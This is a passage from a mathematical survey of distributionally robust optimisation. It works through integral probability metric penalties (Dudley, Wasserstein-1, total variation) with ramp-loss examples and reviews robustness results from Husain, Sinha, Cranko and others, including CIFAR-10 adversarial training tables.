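$$\Lambda_\varepsilon(h)\le\varepsilon\,\inf_b\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h-b).$$

For the Dudley metric, the best constant is again the one halfway between the lowest and highest loss. It reduces the height to half the spread and leaves the Lipschitz constant alone. Hence

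$$\sup_{Q:\,d_D(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[h]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[h]+\varepsilon\Big(\frac{\mathrm{osc}(h)}2+\mathrm{Lip}(h)\Big).$$

When a loss is nonnegative, as most training losses are, subtracting the constant at least halves the height term. For example, if a loss ranges from 4 to 5 and has slope 1, the bound falls from $6\varepsilon$ to $1.5\varepsilon$.

The corresponding bounds are $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ for Wasserstein-1 and $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{osc}(h)/2$ for total variation, so the Dudley bound is the sum of the other two. (Under some conditions the Wasserstein bound is an equality.)

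The same method produces penalties for less familiar metrics, such as the Fisher IPM, whose test functions have an average square of at most 1 under some distribution $\mu$. The best constant is then the mean of the loss under $\mu$, and the bound is $\varepsilon$ times the standard deviation. If $\mu=P$, the metric is the square root of the χ² divergence, so its neighbourhoods contain only reweightings of the data.

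### A ramp loss under three metrics

Let the loss be $h(x)=\min(1,\max(0,x))$, which is 0 for negative $x$, rises with slope 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, and stays at 1 after that. Its spread and its Lipschitz constant are both 1. Let $P$ put all its mass at 0, where the loss is 0, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Metric | Upper bound on the penalty | A worst distribution | Its average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
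| Dudley | $0.1\times(0.5+1)=0.15$ | 15% of the mass at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.15 |
| Wasserstein-1 | $0.1\times1=0.10$ | 10% at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.10 |
| Total variation | $0.1\times0.5=0.05$ | 5% at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.05 |

Each of these distributions is at distance exactly 0.1 from $P$. In the Dudley case, point masses at 0 and 1 are 2/3 apart, so moving 0.15 of the mass between them gives a distance of $0.15\times2/3=0.1$. The average losses under these distributions reach the upper bounds, so the bounds are the exact penalties.

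Other distributions also attain the worst case. Under total variation, the 5% could sit at 1,000 instead of 1. Under Wasserstein-1, the adversary could move all the mass to 0.1, or use any other distribution on $[0,1]$ with mean 0.1. Under the Dudley metric, a radius of 0.1 allows a uniform shift of only about 0.105, which raises the average loss by the same amount. The adversary does better by moving a small share of the mass up the whole ramp. Placing 20% of the mass at 0.5 and 5% at 2 also gives a Dudley distance of 0.1 and an average loss of 0.15.

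The exact penalty also depends on where $P$ puts its mass. If all the mass is at 0.5, the upper bound for the Dudley metric is still 0.15, but the exact penalty is 0.125. To show this, let $h_2$ be the larger of $h$ and 0.5. The remainder $h_1=h-h_2$ is never positive and equals 0 at the data, so $J_P(h_1)=0$. Since $h_2$ has spread 0.5 and slope 1, it contributes $0.1\times1.25=0.125$. The adversary attains this value by moving a quarter of the mass from 0.5 to 1. If all the mass is at 1, the loss is already at its maximum, so the exact penalty is 0, but the upper bound is still 0.15. Training with $\varepsilon(\mathrm{osc}(h)/2+\mathrm{Lip}(h))$ can therefore penalise steep stretches of the loss that no adversary could exploit.

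For the Dudley metric, the exact worst case reduces to a choice of two numbers. Repeating the duality argument with the metric's transport form, in which the cost of a move has a cap, gives for a bounded continuous loss

$$\sup_{Q:\,d_D(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[h]=\inf_{L,B\ge0}\Big\{\varepsilon\Big(L+\frac B2\Big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\sup_z\big\{h(z)-\min\{L\,d(x,z),\,B\}\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

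Here $L$ is the allowed slope and $B$ the allowed range. If they equal $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ and $\mathrm{osc}(h)$, no move raises the loss by more than the formula subtracts for it, so the inner supremum is $h(x)$ and the formula gives the upper bound. Smaller values of $L$ and $B$ reduce the first term, but the formula then adds any rise in loss beyond what they allow. For the ramp with $P$ at 0.5, the best values are $L=1$ and $B=0.5$.

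With $n$ training records, the expectation is the average result of $n$ separate searches, one per record. These searches resemble those in the method of Sinha and colleagues, but the penalty for moving a record never exceeds $B$, so each search has to cover the whole data space.

### A linear charge instead of a radius

Suppose the adversary may choose any distribution but pays $\lambda$ per unit of distance:

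$$C(\lambda)=\sup_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\lambda\,d_{\mathcal F}(Q,P)\big\}.$$

By the basic inequality, the adversary can raise the average loss by at most $\Theta(h)$ per unit of distance from $P$. Once $\lambda$ reaches $\Theta(h)$, the adversary gains nothing by moving away from $P$, so $C(\lambda)$ is the ordinary average loss. Subtracting the best constant from $h$ lowers this threshold, which becomes $\mathrm{osc}(h)/2+\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ for the Dudley metric.

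For the ramp with $P$ at 0, the threshold for $\lambda$ is 1.5. Moving a share $m$ of the mass from 0 to 1 raises the average loss by $m$ and the penalty by $2\lambda m/3$. The net gain is proportional to $m$, so the adversary moves all the mass when $\lambda$ is below the threshold and none when it is above. With a fixed radius of 0.1 instead of a penalty, the adversary moves 15% of the mass.

Because of this threshold, a model whose spread and slope already satisfy $\mathrm{osc}(h)/2+\mathrm{Lip}(h)\le\lambda$ incurs no penalty, and the objective does not favour making its loss any flatter. The squared transport cost that Sinha and colleagues use has no such threshold. Where the loss has a non-zero gradient, a small move can raise it in proportion to the move's length, while the transport cost grows with the square of that length. Some move therefore raises the loss by more than its weighted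 transport cost, however large the weight.

Duality relates the two problems. Writing $R(\varepsilon)$ for the worst-case risk at radius $\varepsilon$,

$$R(\varepsilon)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\{\lambda\varepsilon+C(\lambda)\},\qquad C(\lambda)=\sup_{\varepsilon\ge0}\{R(\varepsilon)-\lambda\varepsilon\}.$$

In the ramp example, $C(\lambda)=\max\{0,\,1-2\lambda/3\}$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the sum $\lambda\varepsilon+C(\lambda)$ is smallest at $\lambda=1.5$, where it equals 0.15. The minimising $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case risk grows with the radius. For the ramp this rate is 1.5 up to a radius of 2/3, where all the mass has reached 1 and the risk stops growing. Every radius below 2/3 gives the same minimising $\lambda$, so someone who tunes $\lambda$ cannot tell from its value which radius the model is robust to.

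### When the penalty equals its upper bound

Husain's Theorem 2 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for $\Lambda_\varepsilon(h)=\varepsilon\Theta(h)$. There must be a distribution $\mu$ for which $h$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\hat h]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat h]+\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(\hat h)$$

over all bounded functions $\hat h$. Husain interprets this as the training of a critic, a function that separates $P$ from $\mu$ and pays a penalty for its own size.

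The condition has a simpler form. Doubling $\hat h$ doubles the whole expression, so its infimum is either 0 or minus infinity, and it is 0 exactly when $\mu$ lies in the neighbourhood of $P$. The theorem therefore requires a distribution $\mu$ in the neighbourhood with

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[h]-\mathbb{E}_P[h]=\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h),$$

which means that the basic inequality holds with equality. For the Dudley metric and $P$ at 0, the ramp minus 1/2 meets this condition, with 15% of the mass at 1. The ramp itself fails it, because its uncentred size is 2 and $\varepsilon\Theta(h)=0.2$. The same is true of every loss that is never negative, apart from the zero function, so the constant always has to come off first.

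Both versions of the paper print the theorem as $\Lambda_\varepsilon(h)=\Theta(h)$, without the factor $\varepsilon$, and the examples for MMD and total variation also omit it. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the text before the theorem and the argument in the preprint's appendix both use $\varepsilon\Theta(h)$. The paper also states equality "for all ε > 0", but the condition has to hold separately at each radius. A bounded loss of non-zero size, such as the ramp minus 1/2, cannot satisfy it at every radius because the penalty never exceeds $J_P(h)$.

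Husain also applies the theorem to a critic trained to score one distribution, $P_+$, high and another, $P_-$, low, and concludes that its average score stays positive throughout the neighbourhood of $P_+$ and negative throughout that of $P_-$. This does not follow. By the scaling argument, a minimising critic of non-zero size exists only if $P_+$ and $P_-$ are exactly $\varepsilon$ apart. Each distribution then lies in the other's neighbourhood, and the lowest average score in the neighbourhood of $P_+$ is the average score under $P_-$.

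The published version adds a more useful application, which is to certify an existing binary classifier. If $h$ is the classifier's score and $\mathbb{E}_P[h]-\varepsilon\Theta(-h)$ is at least 0, the average score is non-negative for every distribution in the neighbourhood. Suppose the scores range from −1 to 1, with a maximum slope of 2 and an average of 0.5. With a Dudley radius of 0.1, the average stays at or above $0.5-0.1\times3=0.2$, though individual inputs can still have negative scores. Husain's third theorem gives a similar bound for generative adversarial networks.

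### Assumptions and reception

The published theorem requires a compact data space, while the preprint requires only a Polish space, a broad class that includes the real line. Both versions apply to bounded measurable functions. Compactness matters because the proof uses a compact set of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for a closed data space in $\mathbb{R}^d$, the set of all distributions is weakly compact only if the data space is bounded.

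A counterexample shows that the preprint's version is too general. Suppose the possible data are the positive integers, $P$ puts all its mass on 1, and the loss is 0 at 1 and 1 everywhere else. For each $n\ge2$, let the test functions include the function that is 1 from 2 to $n$ and 0 elsewhere, together with its negative, and let there be no others. The distance from $P$ to $Q$ is then the share of $Q$'s mass above 1, so for $\varepsilon<1$ the worst-case risk is $\varepsilon$, but the formula gives 1. Any weighted average of finitely many test functions is 0 beyond some number, so the limits of these averages, which the preprint takes in the uniform norm, tend to 0. Therefore, for any choice of $h_2$, $h_1$ is 0 at 1 and approaches 1 for large numbers, so $J_P(h_1)$ is at least 1.

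Adding a point at infinity makes this space compact. If the loss at that point is 1, the formula becomes correct, because all the test functions are 0 there and the adversary can move all the mass there without adding any distance. If the loss there is 0, the worst-case risk is again $\varepsilon$ but the formula still gives 1, even though the example meets the published assumptions. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, such as continuity of the loss and the test functions. This problem does not arise for the Dudley metric when the loss is continuous and the data space is compact, and the upper bound from the basic inequality does not need compactness.

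Husain's example uses the loss $h(t)=\sin 2t+t$ on the whole real line, a normal distribution centred at 0, the Wasserstein-1 distance and $\varepsilon=1$. It falls outside the assumptions of both versions of the theorem, because the loss is unbounded and the line is not compact. The Lipschitz constant is 3, so the usual penalty is 3. Taking $h_1=\sin 2t$ and $h_2=t$ gives a smaller penalty of $1+1=2$. This bound is valid even without those assumptions, because it needs only the easy half of the theorem. If the normal distribution is narrow enough, 2 is also the exact increase in risk. The adversary moves the mass to peaks of the sine so that the mean rises by 1, which adds 1 from the sine and 1 from the linear term. Under the Dudley metric, the same loss has an infinite worst-case risk at every positive radius.

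Kuhn and colleagues summarise the theorem in one sentence of their survey, as a deep connection between DRO and regularised empirical risk minimisation that holds whenever an IPM defines the neighbourhood. This is a fair summary of the identity, but it omits that the exact penalty depends on $P$ and that a familiar regulariser, such as a norm or a Lipschitz constant, is in general only an upper bound on that penalty. Their definition of an IPM requires the test class to contain $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, which Husain does not assume.

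The four NeurIPS reviewers of Husain's paper found no errors in the theory, and one called the unified treatment of IPMs its greatest strength. Their main complaint was the lack of practical evidence. One reviewer found it "a little frustrating" that there was no experiment even on a small dataset. Another wanted a toy experiment, and a third asked for a plot or experiment comparing the new bounds with the older, looser ones. The fourth also wanted a link to practice but did not consider it crucial. Two of the four reviewers leaned slightly towards rejection, but the conference accepted the paper, and the published version still has no experiments. This leaves a gap for anyone who wants to use the Dudley penalty, because the theorem does not give a way to compute the spread or the Lipschitz constant of a network's loss, or show whether penalising them improves accuracy on changed data.

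### Gauge sets

Wei, Yu and Zhang, in *A Gauge Set Framework for Flexible Robustness Design*, derive a formula of the same shape for a wider range of neighbourhoods. They describe $Q$ by a reweighting $\nu$ of $P$, with $\nu=1$ for $P$ itself. A gauge set $V$ is a convex set of permitted deviations around zero, and the gauge $\lVert\nu-1\rVert_V$ is the factor by which $V$ must grow to contain $\nu-1$. If this factor may be at most $\varepsilon$, the worst-case risk is

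$$\inf_{\alpha,\,w}\big\{\alpha+\mathbb{E}_P[w]+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_{V^\circ}\;:\;\alpha+w\ge h\big\}.$$

The polar set $V^\circ$ contains the functions $w$ whose product with every deviation in $V$ averages at most 1 under $P$. For an IPM, this set takes the place of the test class. For a given $w$, the smallest permitted $\alpha$ is the supremum of $h-w$. Substituting this value gives $\mathbb{E}_P[h]+J_P(h-w)+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_{V^\circ}$, which is Husain's expression with $h_2=w$.

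The formula also covers φ-divergences, limits on moments, and conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Neighbourhoods can be combined by adding their gauge sets, which adds their penalties. For example, the penalty is the Lipschitz constant for the Wasserstein-1 set and half the spread for the total variation set, so adding these two sets gives the Dudley penalty.

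This sum explains the numbers in the ramp example. A distribution $Q$ lies in the Dudley neighbourhood when the change from $P$ to $Q$ can be split into two parts, one with Wasserstein-1 size at most $\varepsilon$ and the other with total variation at most $\varepsilon$. Of the 15% of the mass that moves to 1 in the example, 10% uses up the Wasserstein limit and 5% uses up the total variation limit. The Dudley distance is therefore the smallest possible value, over all such splits, of the larger of the two sizes, whereas the flat metric is the smallest possible value of their sum.

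A designer can also require $Q$ to satisfy both limits at once, by intersecting the gauge sets. The penalty then lets $w$ consist of several functions, each measured by a different gauge. In the ramp example with both radii at 0.1, the adversary can move only 5% of the mass to 1, and the worst-case risk falls from 0.15 to 0.05. Wei and colleagues illustrate such combinations with a planner placing an emergency response centre. A φ-divergence accounts for changes in how often incidents occur, and a Wasserstein distance with different limits for different districts accounts for poor records in some districts.

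Their equality requires a continuous loss that is either bounded or limited in its growth, and in the second case the distributions in the neighbourhood must have correspondingly thin tails. The data space need not be compact. They also assume that $P$ has full support, so that reweightings of $P$ can approximate distributions elsewhere in the data space. The empirical distribution of a finite sample from a continuous space does not have full support, but for some gauges, including those of Wasserstein-1 and total variation, they give a separate finite formula that is exact for such distributions. When the loss is not continuous, the expression above is still an upper bound on the worst-case risk over the reweightings.

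## Wasserstein penalties and adversarial training

For Wasserstein-1, the worst-case risk is at most the average loss plus $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$. Researchers call training with this bound Lipschitz regularisation. Much more has been written about it than about the Dudley bound, including exact results for linear models and several methods for training neural networks.

### When the Lipschitz penalty is exact

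The logistic loss $h(x)=\log(1+e^x)$ is convex, and its slope rises towards 1 without reaching it, so $\mathrm{Lip}(h)=1$. Let $P$ put all its mass at 0, where the slope is only 1/2. Each of the following changes moves $P$ by a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.1.

| Change | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|
| All the mass moves by 0.1 | 0.051 |
| 1% of the mass moves by 10 | 0.093 |
| 0.1% of the mass moves by 100 | 0.099 |

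The increase in average loss approaches $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)=0.1$ as the adversary moves a smaller and smaller share of the mass farther and farther out, to where the loss is steepest. The worst-case risk therefore equals the average loss plus the full penalty, although no distribution attains it.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, use distributions of this kind to describe the worst case for linear models. In linear regression the loss has the form $L(\langle w,x\rangle-y)$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. If $L$ is convex and Lipschitz, and the data may take any real value, the worst-case risk is exactly

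$$\mathbb{E}_P[h]+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(L)\,\lVert (w,-1)\rVert_*.$$

The dual norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ gives the largest change in the prediction error when the data point moves by one unit. If the adversary can change only the inputs, the norm applies to $w$ alone. The same holds for linear classifiers with fixed labels, where the penalty for the hinge and logistic losses is $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$.

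These penalties are familiar from statistics. When the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the lasso penalty. Euclidean distance gives the Euclidean norm of the weights. Training a linear classifier with either penalty therefore minimises a worst-case risk, and the penalty's coefficient is the radius of the neighbourhood. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that a neighbourhood with fixed labels treats every recorded label as correct. They prefer to set a finite distance between different labels, so that the adversary can change them too.

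The equality assumes that the data can take arbitrarily large values. Suppose that $x$ in the logistic example cannot exceed 1. The adversary's best choice is then to move 10% of the mass to 1, which raises the average loss by 0.062. But the Lipschitz penalty is 0.073, because the steepest slope in the permitted range is 0.731. Pixel intensities and many medical measurements have known limits. For piecewise linear losses, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a convex programme that takes such limits into account and computes the exact worst case.

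The equality also depends on the adversary being able to split a record. In classical robust optimisation, the adversary moves each training record as a whole, subject only to a limit on the average distance. With a single record at 0 and a limit of 0.1, the loss can then rise by only 0.051. For linear models with unrestricted inputs, the worst case is the same with or without splitting if, for every choice of weights, at least one training record lies where the loss has its steepest slope. The hinge loss meets this condition when no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly. The logistic loss never meets it, because its slope approaches a maximum steepness without reaching it.

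### Losses that are not convex

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its input, so the equality for convex losses does not carry over. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, measure how far the worst case can fall short of the penalty. They use the convex envelope $\mathrm{co}\,h$, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds $h$. Replacing $h$ by its envelope can only lower the worst-case risk, and the equality holds for the envelope because it is convex. Hence

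$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{co}\,h)-\mathbb{E}_P[h-\mathrm{co}\,h]\;\le\;\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\mathbb{E}_P[h]\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h).$$

The middle term is also never negative, because the adversary can leave the data unchanged. If $h$ is convex, it equals its envelope, so the two outer terms are equal. The result holds for any data distribution with a finite average loss, not only empirical ones.

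Husain's example $h(t)=\sin 2t+t$ shows how wide the range can be. Its envelope is $t-1$, which has slope 1, and under a normal distribution centred at 0 the loss is on average 1 above the envelope. At radius 10, the increase in risk is therefore between 9 and 30. The exact increase is 11, with 10 from the linear term and 1 from the sine, so the Lipschitz penalty of 30 is almost three times the exact increase.

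For a bounded loss on the whole real line, the envelope is constant, so the lower bound is no better than zero. With the ramp loss, the true penalty equals the Lipschitz penalty for data at 0 and is zero for data at 1, so both extremes can occur. Cranko and colleagues prove that the largest shortfall, over all distributions on a region where the loss attains its maximum, equals the limit given by the envelope.

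They also compared the two sides numerically. They built 100 random classifiers by adding up Gaussian kernels centred on MNIST digits, and estimated each one's loss under a gradient attack. This loss was close to the average loss plus the Lipschitz penalty. The agreement is encouraging, but these classifiers were not trained networks.

### Charging the adversary for squared distance

Sinha and colleagues avoided the Lipschitz constant of the loss by charging the adversary $\gamma$ per unit of squared distance. The search for each example $z_0$ then has the value

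$$\varphi_\gamma(z_0)=\max_z\big\{h(z)-\gamma\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2\big\}.$$

In one dimension, the second derivative of the expression in brackets is $h''(z)-2\gamma$. If $h''$ never exceeds $K$ and $\gamma>K/2$, this is negative everywhere, so the expression has only one peak. In higher dimensions, $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of $h$, which measures how sharply the loss can curve, not how steep it is.

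The ramp loss does not satisfy the condition for any $\gamma$, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin. Suppose $\gamma=2$ and an example sits at −0.05. The loss is flat there, so gradient ascent does not move. The best point is 0.2, where the loss of 0.2 minus the penalty of $2\times0.25^2=0.125$ gives a net gain of 0.075. Networks with ReLU units have the same kind of kink, so Sinha and colleagues recommended smooth units instead. The squared distance is also essential. A penalty proportional to plain distance, as for Wasserstein-1, has no curvature along a straight line away from $z_0$, and neither does the capped penalty in the Dudley problem, so increasing either one cannot make the search objective concave.

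Training alternates between the search and an ordinary parameter update that uses the gradient of the loss at the perturbed example. When the concavity condition holds, the method approaches a stationary point of the penalised objective at the same rate as stochastic gradient descent in ordinary training with a smooth loss.

The search also gives a certificate for a fixed radius. For every $\gamma\ge0$,

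$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[h]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\gamma],$$

where $\rho$ limits the average squared distance. The two sides are equal when $\rho$ is the average squared distance that the examples moved in the search. If $P$ is the training sample, a guarantee for the population needs an extra term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and grows with the richness of the model class. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. One can instead apply the inequality to a test set. It then bounds the average loss on those test examples under any pointwise attack whose squared length is at most $\rho$, with no statistical term. Either way, the bound is valid only if the search finds the true maximum for every example.

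The first experiment used two-dimensional data whose label depended on the distance from the origin. A small network with smooth units learned an almost symmetrical boundary, shifted outwards from the inner class, which made up 70% of the data. The boundary was lopsided with ReLU units, as it was with ordinary training and a simpler form of adversarial training.

On MNIST, they trained a convolutional network with $\gamma\approx0.37$. The search was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the guarantee did not fully apply even at this $\gamma$. Every method they compared kept at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Theirs made fewer errors than the others under small projected-gradient attacks. When they halved $\gamma$ to allow larger perturbations, the search stopped being concave for more than 10% of the images and the differences between methods shrank. Against large attacks,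 their method did worse than networks trained directly on attacks that limit the change in each pixel.

The gains were clearest in a control task where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. One agent was trained in the usual way and another against perturbed states, and then the physics was changed.

| Environment | Ordinary agent (steps) | Robust agent (steps) |
|---|---|---|
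| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are averages over 1,000 trials. The robust agent performed no worse in the original environment and learned faster there, which Sinha and colleagues tentatively attribute to better exploration. The experiment did not compare the agent with other robust methods, because those methods need an attack radius, which is not well defined when it changes with the agent's behaviour.

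### Certificates for pointwise attacks

Pairing each input with its version after a pointwise attack of size $\delta$ transports the original distribution to the attacked one over an average distance of at most $\delta$. The attacked distribution therefore lies in the Wasserstein-1 ball of radius $\delta$ around the original. Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018) show in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* that the worst-case risk over this ball is thus an upper bound on the loss under the attack.

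The same pairing works for the Dudley metric. Moving mass by a distance $d$ contributes at most $2d/(2+d)$ per unit of mass, and this grows with $d$, so the attacked distribution is within

$$\varepsilon_D=\frac{2\delta}{2+\delta}$$

of the original. Neither radius can be smaller in general, because an attack that moves a point mass by exactly $\delta$ reaches both. Putting $\varepsilon_D$ into the Dudley bound gives a certificate for the rise in average loss:

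$$\varepsilon_D\Big(\frac{\mathrm{osc}(h)}2+\mathrm{Lip}(h)\Big)=\frac{\delta}{2+\delta}\,\mathrm{osc}(h)+\frac{2}{2+\delta}\,\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(h).$$

The two fractions on the right add up to 1, so the certificate is a weighted average of $\mathrm{osc}(h)$ and $\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$. Each of these is already a valid bound. No change of input can raise the loss by more than its spread, and a move of length $\delta$ cannot raise it by more than $\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$. A weighted average is never below the smaller of its two parts, so for pointwise attacks the Dudley certificate never beats

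$$\min\{\mathrm{osc}(h),\;\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)\}.$$

The ramp loss has a spread and a Lipschitz constant of 1. For $\delta=0.1$ the certificates are as follows.

| Metric | Radius that contains the attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Dudley | 0.0952 | 0.143 |
| Total variation | 2 | 1 |

The Dudley certificate is 43% larger than the Wasserstein one. It puts about 95% of its weight on $\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)=0.1$ and the other 5% on the spread, which is ten times as large and so adds nearly half as much again. The flat metric, which limits height and slope separately, gives a smaller certificate of 0.100, because its radius is also 0.1 and the centred ramp has size $\max\{0.5,1\}=1$. Like the Dudley certificate, this certificate cannot be less than the smaller of the two simple bounds.

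Calculating the Dudley penalty more sharply does not close the gap, because the neighbourhood contains changes that the attacker cannot make. The next table gives the exact rise in average loss for the ramp under each type of adversary, using the radii from the table above.

| Position of the data | Pointwise attack | Wasserstein-1 ball | Dudley ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.143 |
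| All at −1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.095 |

When the data are at −1, a move of 0.1 doesn't reach the slope of the ramp, so a pointwise attack has no effect. The Wasserstein adversary moves 5% of the mass a distance of 2, to the top of the ramp. The Dudley adversary can move 9.5% of the mass there, because a long move adds less to the Dudley distance than to the Wasserstein distance.

Cranko and colleagues (2021) identify an adversary between the pointwise and the Wasserstein one. It sets a separate limit on how far each input can move, and only the average limit has to stay below $\delta$. If the loss is continuous and the data distribution has no point masses and lies in a compact region, this adversary can do as much damage as the Wasserstein adversary. The Wasserstein ball therefore differs from a pointwise attack in letting the adversary leave most inputs alone and move a few far. A Dudley neighbourhood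 allows still more of this, so its extra burden is justified only when such large, rare changes are a real concern.

### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then falls as training continues. This is called robust overfitting, and a larger attack budget does not fix it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found it in Wasserstein-based training too. They attribute it to sampling error, the difference between the training sample and the distribution that produced it.

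Their neighbourhood has two stages. The adversary first moves the training distribution $P$ to some $Q'$ within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$, and then changes $Q'$ to some $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\Vert\,Q)\le\gamma$. (Here $\gamma$ is a bound, not a penalty coefficient.) This direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence allows $Q$ to put mass on points where $Q'$ has none. If the adversary removes a fraction $m$ of the mass proportionally from $Q'$ and places it on a new point, the divergence is $-\log(1-m)$. The default $\gamma=0.1$ therefore lets the adversary put 9.5% of the mass anywhere. The result resembles a Dudley neighbourhood, which also limits both transport and replacement, but measures replacement by total variation.

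Liu and colleagues prove that the loss on the true distribution is at most the worst-case training loss, for all models at once, with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\Big(\frac4r\Big)^{m(r)}.$$

Here $r$ is a small length that depends on $\varepsilon$, and $m(r)$ is the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover the data space. A companion theorem covers pointwise attacks on new data if the Wasserstein radius in training is somewhat larger than the size of the attack. Neither theorem assumes a Lipschitz loss.

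The probability is informative only when $\gamma n$ exceeds $m(r)\log(4/r)$, which is hard to satisfy for images. Liu and colleagues argue that the relevant dimension is the intrinsic one, which is about 26 for CIFAR-10. A rough calculation suggests that even 26 dimensions are too many. With 50,000 images, $\gamma=0.1$ and the attack size in their experiments, $r$ is about 0.016 and the condition allows a cover of at most about 900 balls. Covering even a 26-dimensional cube with sides of one tenth of the pixel range takes around $10^{13}$ balls.

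The training algorithm simplifies the neighbourhood. For each batch, it first finds attacked images with UDR, an earlier Wasserstein-based method that adjusts its transport penalty during training. It then gives more weight to the images with the highest loss, as far as the divergence limit allows, without placing mass on new points. Finally, it updates the network on the weighted loss.

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs against attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They tested UDR, pointwise adversarial training and HR, which combines a Kullback–Leibler limit with the Prokhorov metric. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

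| Training method | Clean images | Attacked, best epoch | Attacked, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise adversarial training | 84.80 | 52.91 | 45.16 |
| UDR | 83.87 | 53.23 | 46.60 |
| HR | 83.95 | 51.23 | 47.32 |
| Statistically robust Wasserstein | 83.34 | 51.95 | 48.58 |

The new method's accuracy drops the least between the best and the last epoch, by 3.36 points compared with 7.75 for pointwise training, and is the highest at the end. The method also did best under AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, with 44.1% compared with 42.8% for UDR. However, UDR and even plain adversarial training do better if the network is saved from its best epoch, so the new method reduces the damage from training too long but does not raise peak accuracy. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100 and with a larger network. Stronger reweighting also lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 84.8%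 to 80.4% when $\gamma$ was raised from 0 to 0.2.

### Transport maps and stronger attacks

The concavity condition of Sinha and colleagues is very restrictive for deep networks. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue that a penalty weight large enough to guarantee concavity keeps the perturbed examples so close to the originals that the training objective is almost the ordinary average loss. They note that upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of AlexNet, an early image network, are on the order of $10^6$, and that bounding the curvature is usually harder still. With the smaller penalty weights used in practice, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum.

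Their remedy uses a property of the best attack, viewed as a map $T$ that sends each training example $\hat z_i$ to its attacked version. The best map is cyclically monotone, which means that no exchange of destinations among the examples can reduce the total squared distance. Such an exchange would improve the attack, because it would lower the adversary's distance penalty while leaving the set of attacked examples, and so their average loss, unchanged. The Monge gap of a map is the largest reduction in average squared distance that exchanges can achieve. The adversary's shortfall from the best attack is at least $\gamma$ times this gap.

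Separate gradient searches can violate the property even with two examples in the plane. In a constructed case, examples at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ move to $(2.17,1.98)$ and $(-3.96,-2.00)$, so they cross horizontally. Swapping the two destinations reduces the sum of squared distances by about 8.6 without changing the losses. On a line, such crossings don't occur if the steps are small enough.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose two ways to remove the waste:

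- Multi-start particle ascent runs gradient searches for a whole batch and then lets each example switch to any point found by the others, if that point gives it a higher net gain. The searches continue from the new points. The authors prove that the attack becomes nearly optimal as the batch grows, for any positive charge, if the data distribution has positive density everywhere.
- ICNN-DRO trains a second network to produce the attack. This network computes a convex function, and the attack map is its gradient. Such a map is always cyclically monotone, a fact related to a theorem by Yann Brenier.

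The classifiers in the table were trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. "Separate ascent" is the method of Sinha and colleagues with a penalty coefficient too small for the concavity guarantee. Accuracies are in per cent, and the corruption column averages accuracy over five levels of blur, noise and similar damage.

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | Corruptions | Time (s) |
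|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12 | 0.20 | 87.12 | 81.92 | not given |
| Pointwise adversarial training | 90.05 | 50.26 | 80.28 | 79.89 | 659 |
| Separate ascent | 90.08 | 48.86 | 80.27 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 54.47 | 82.23 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
| ICNN-DRO | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.56 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

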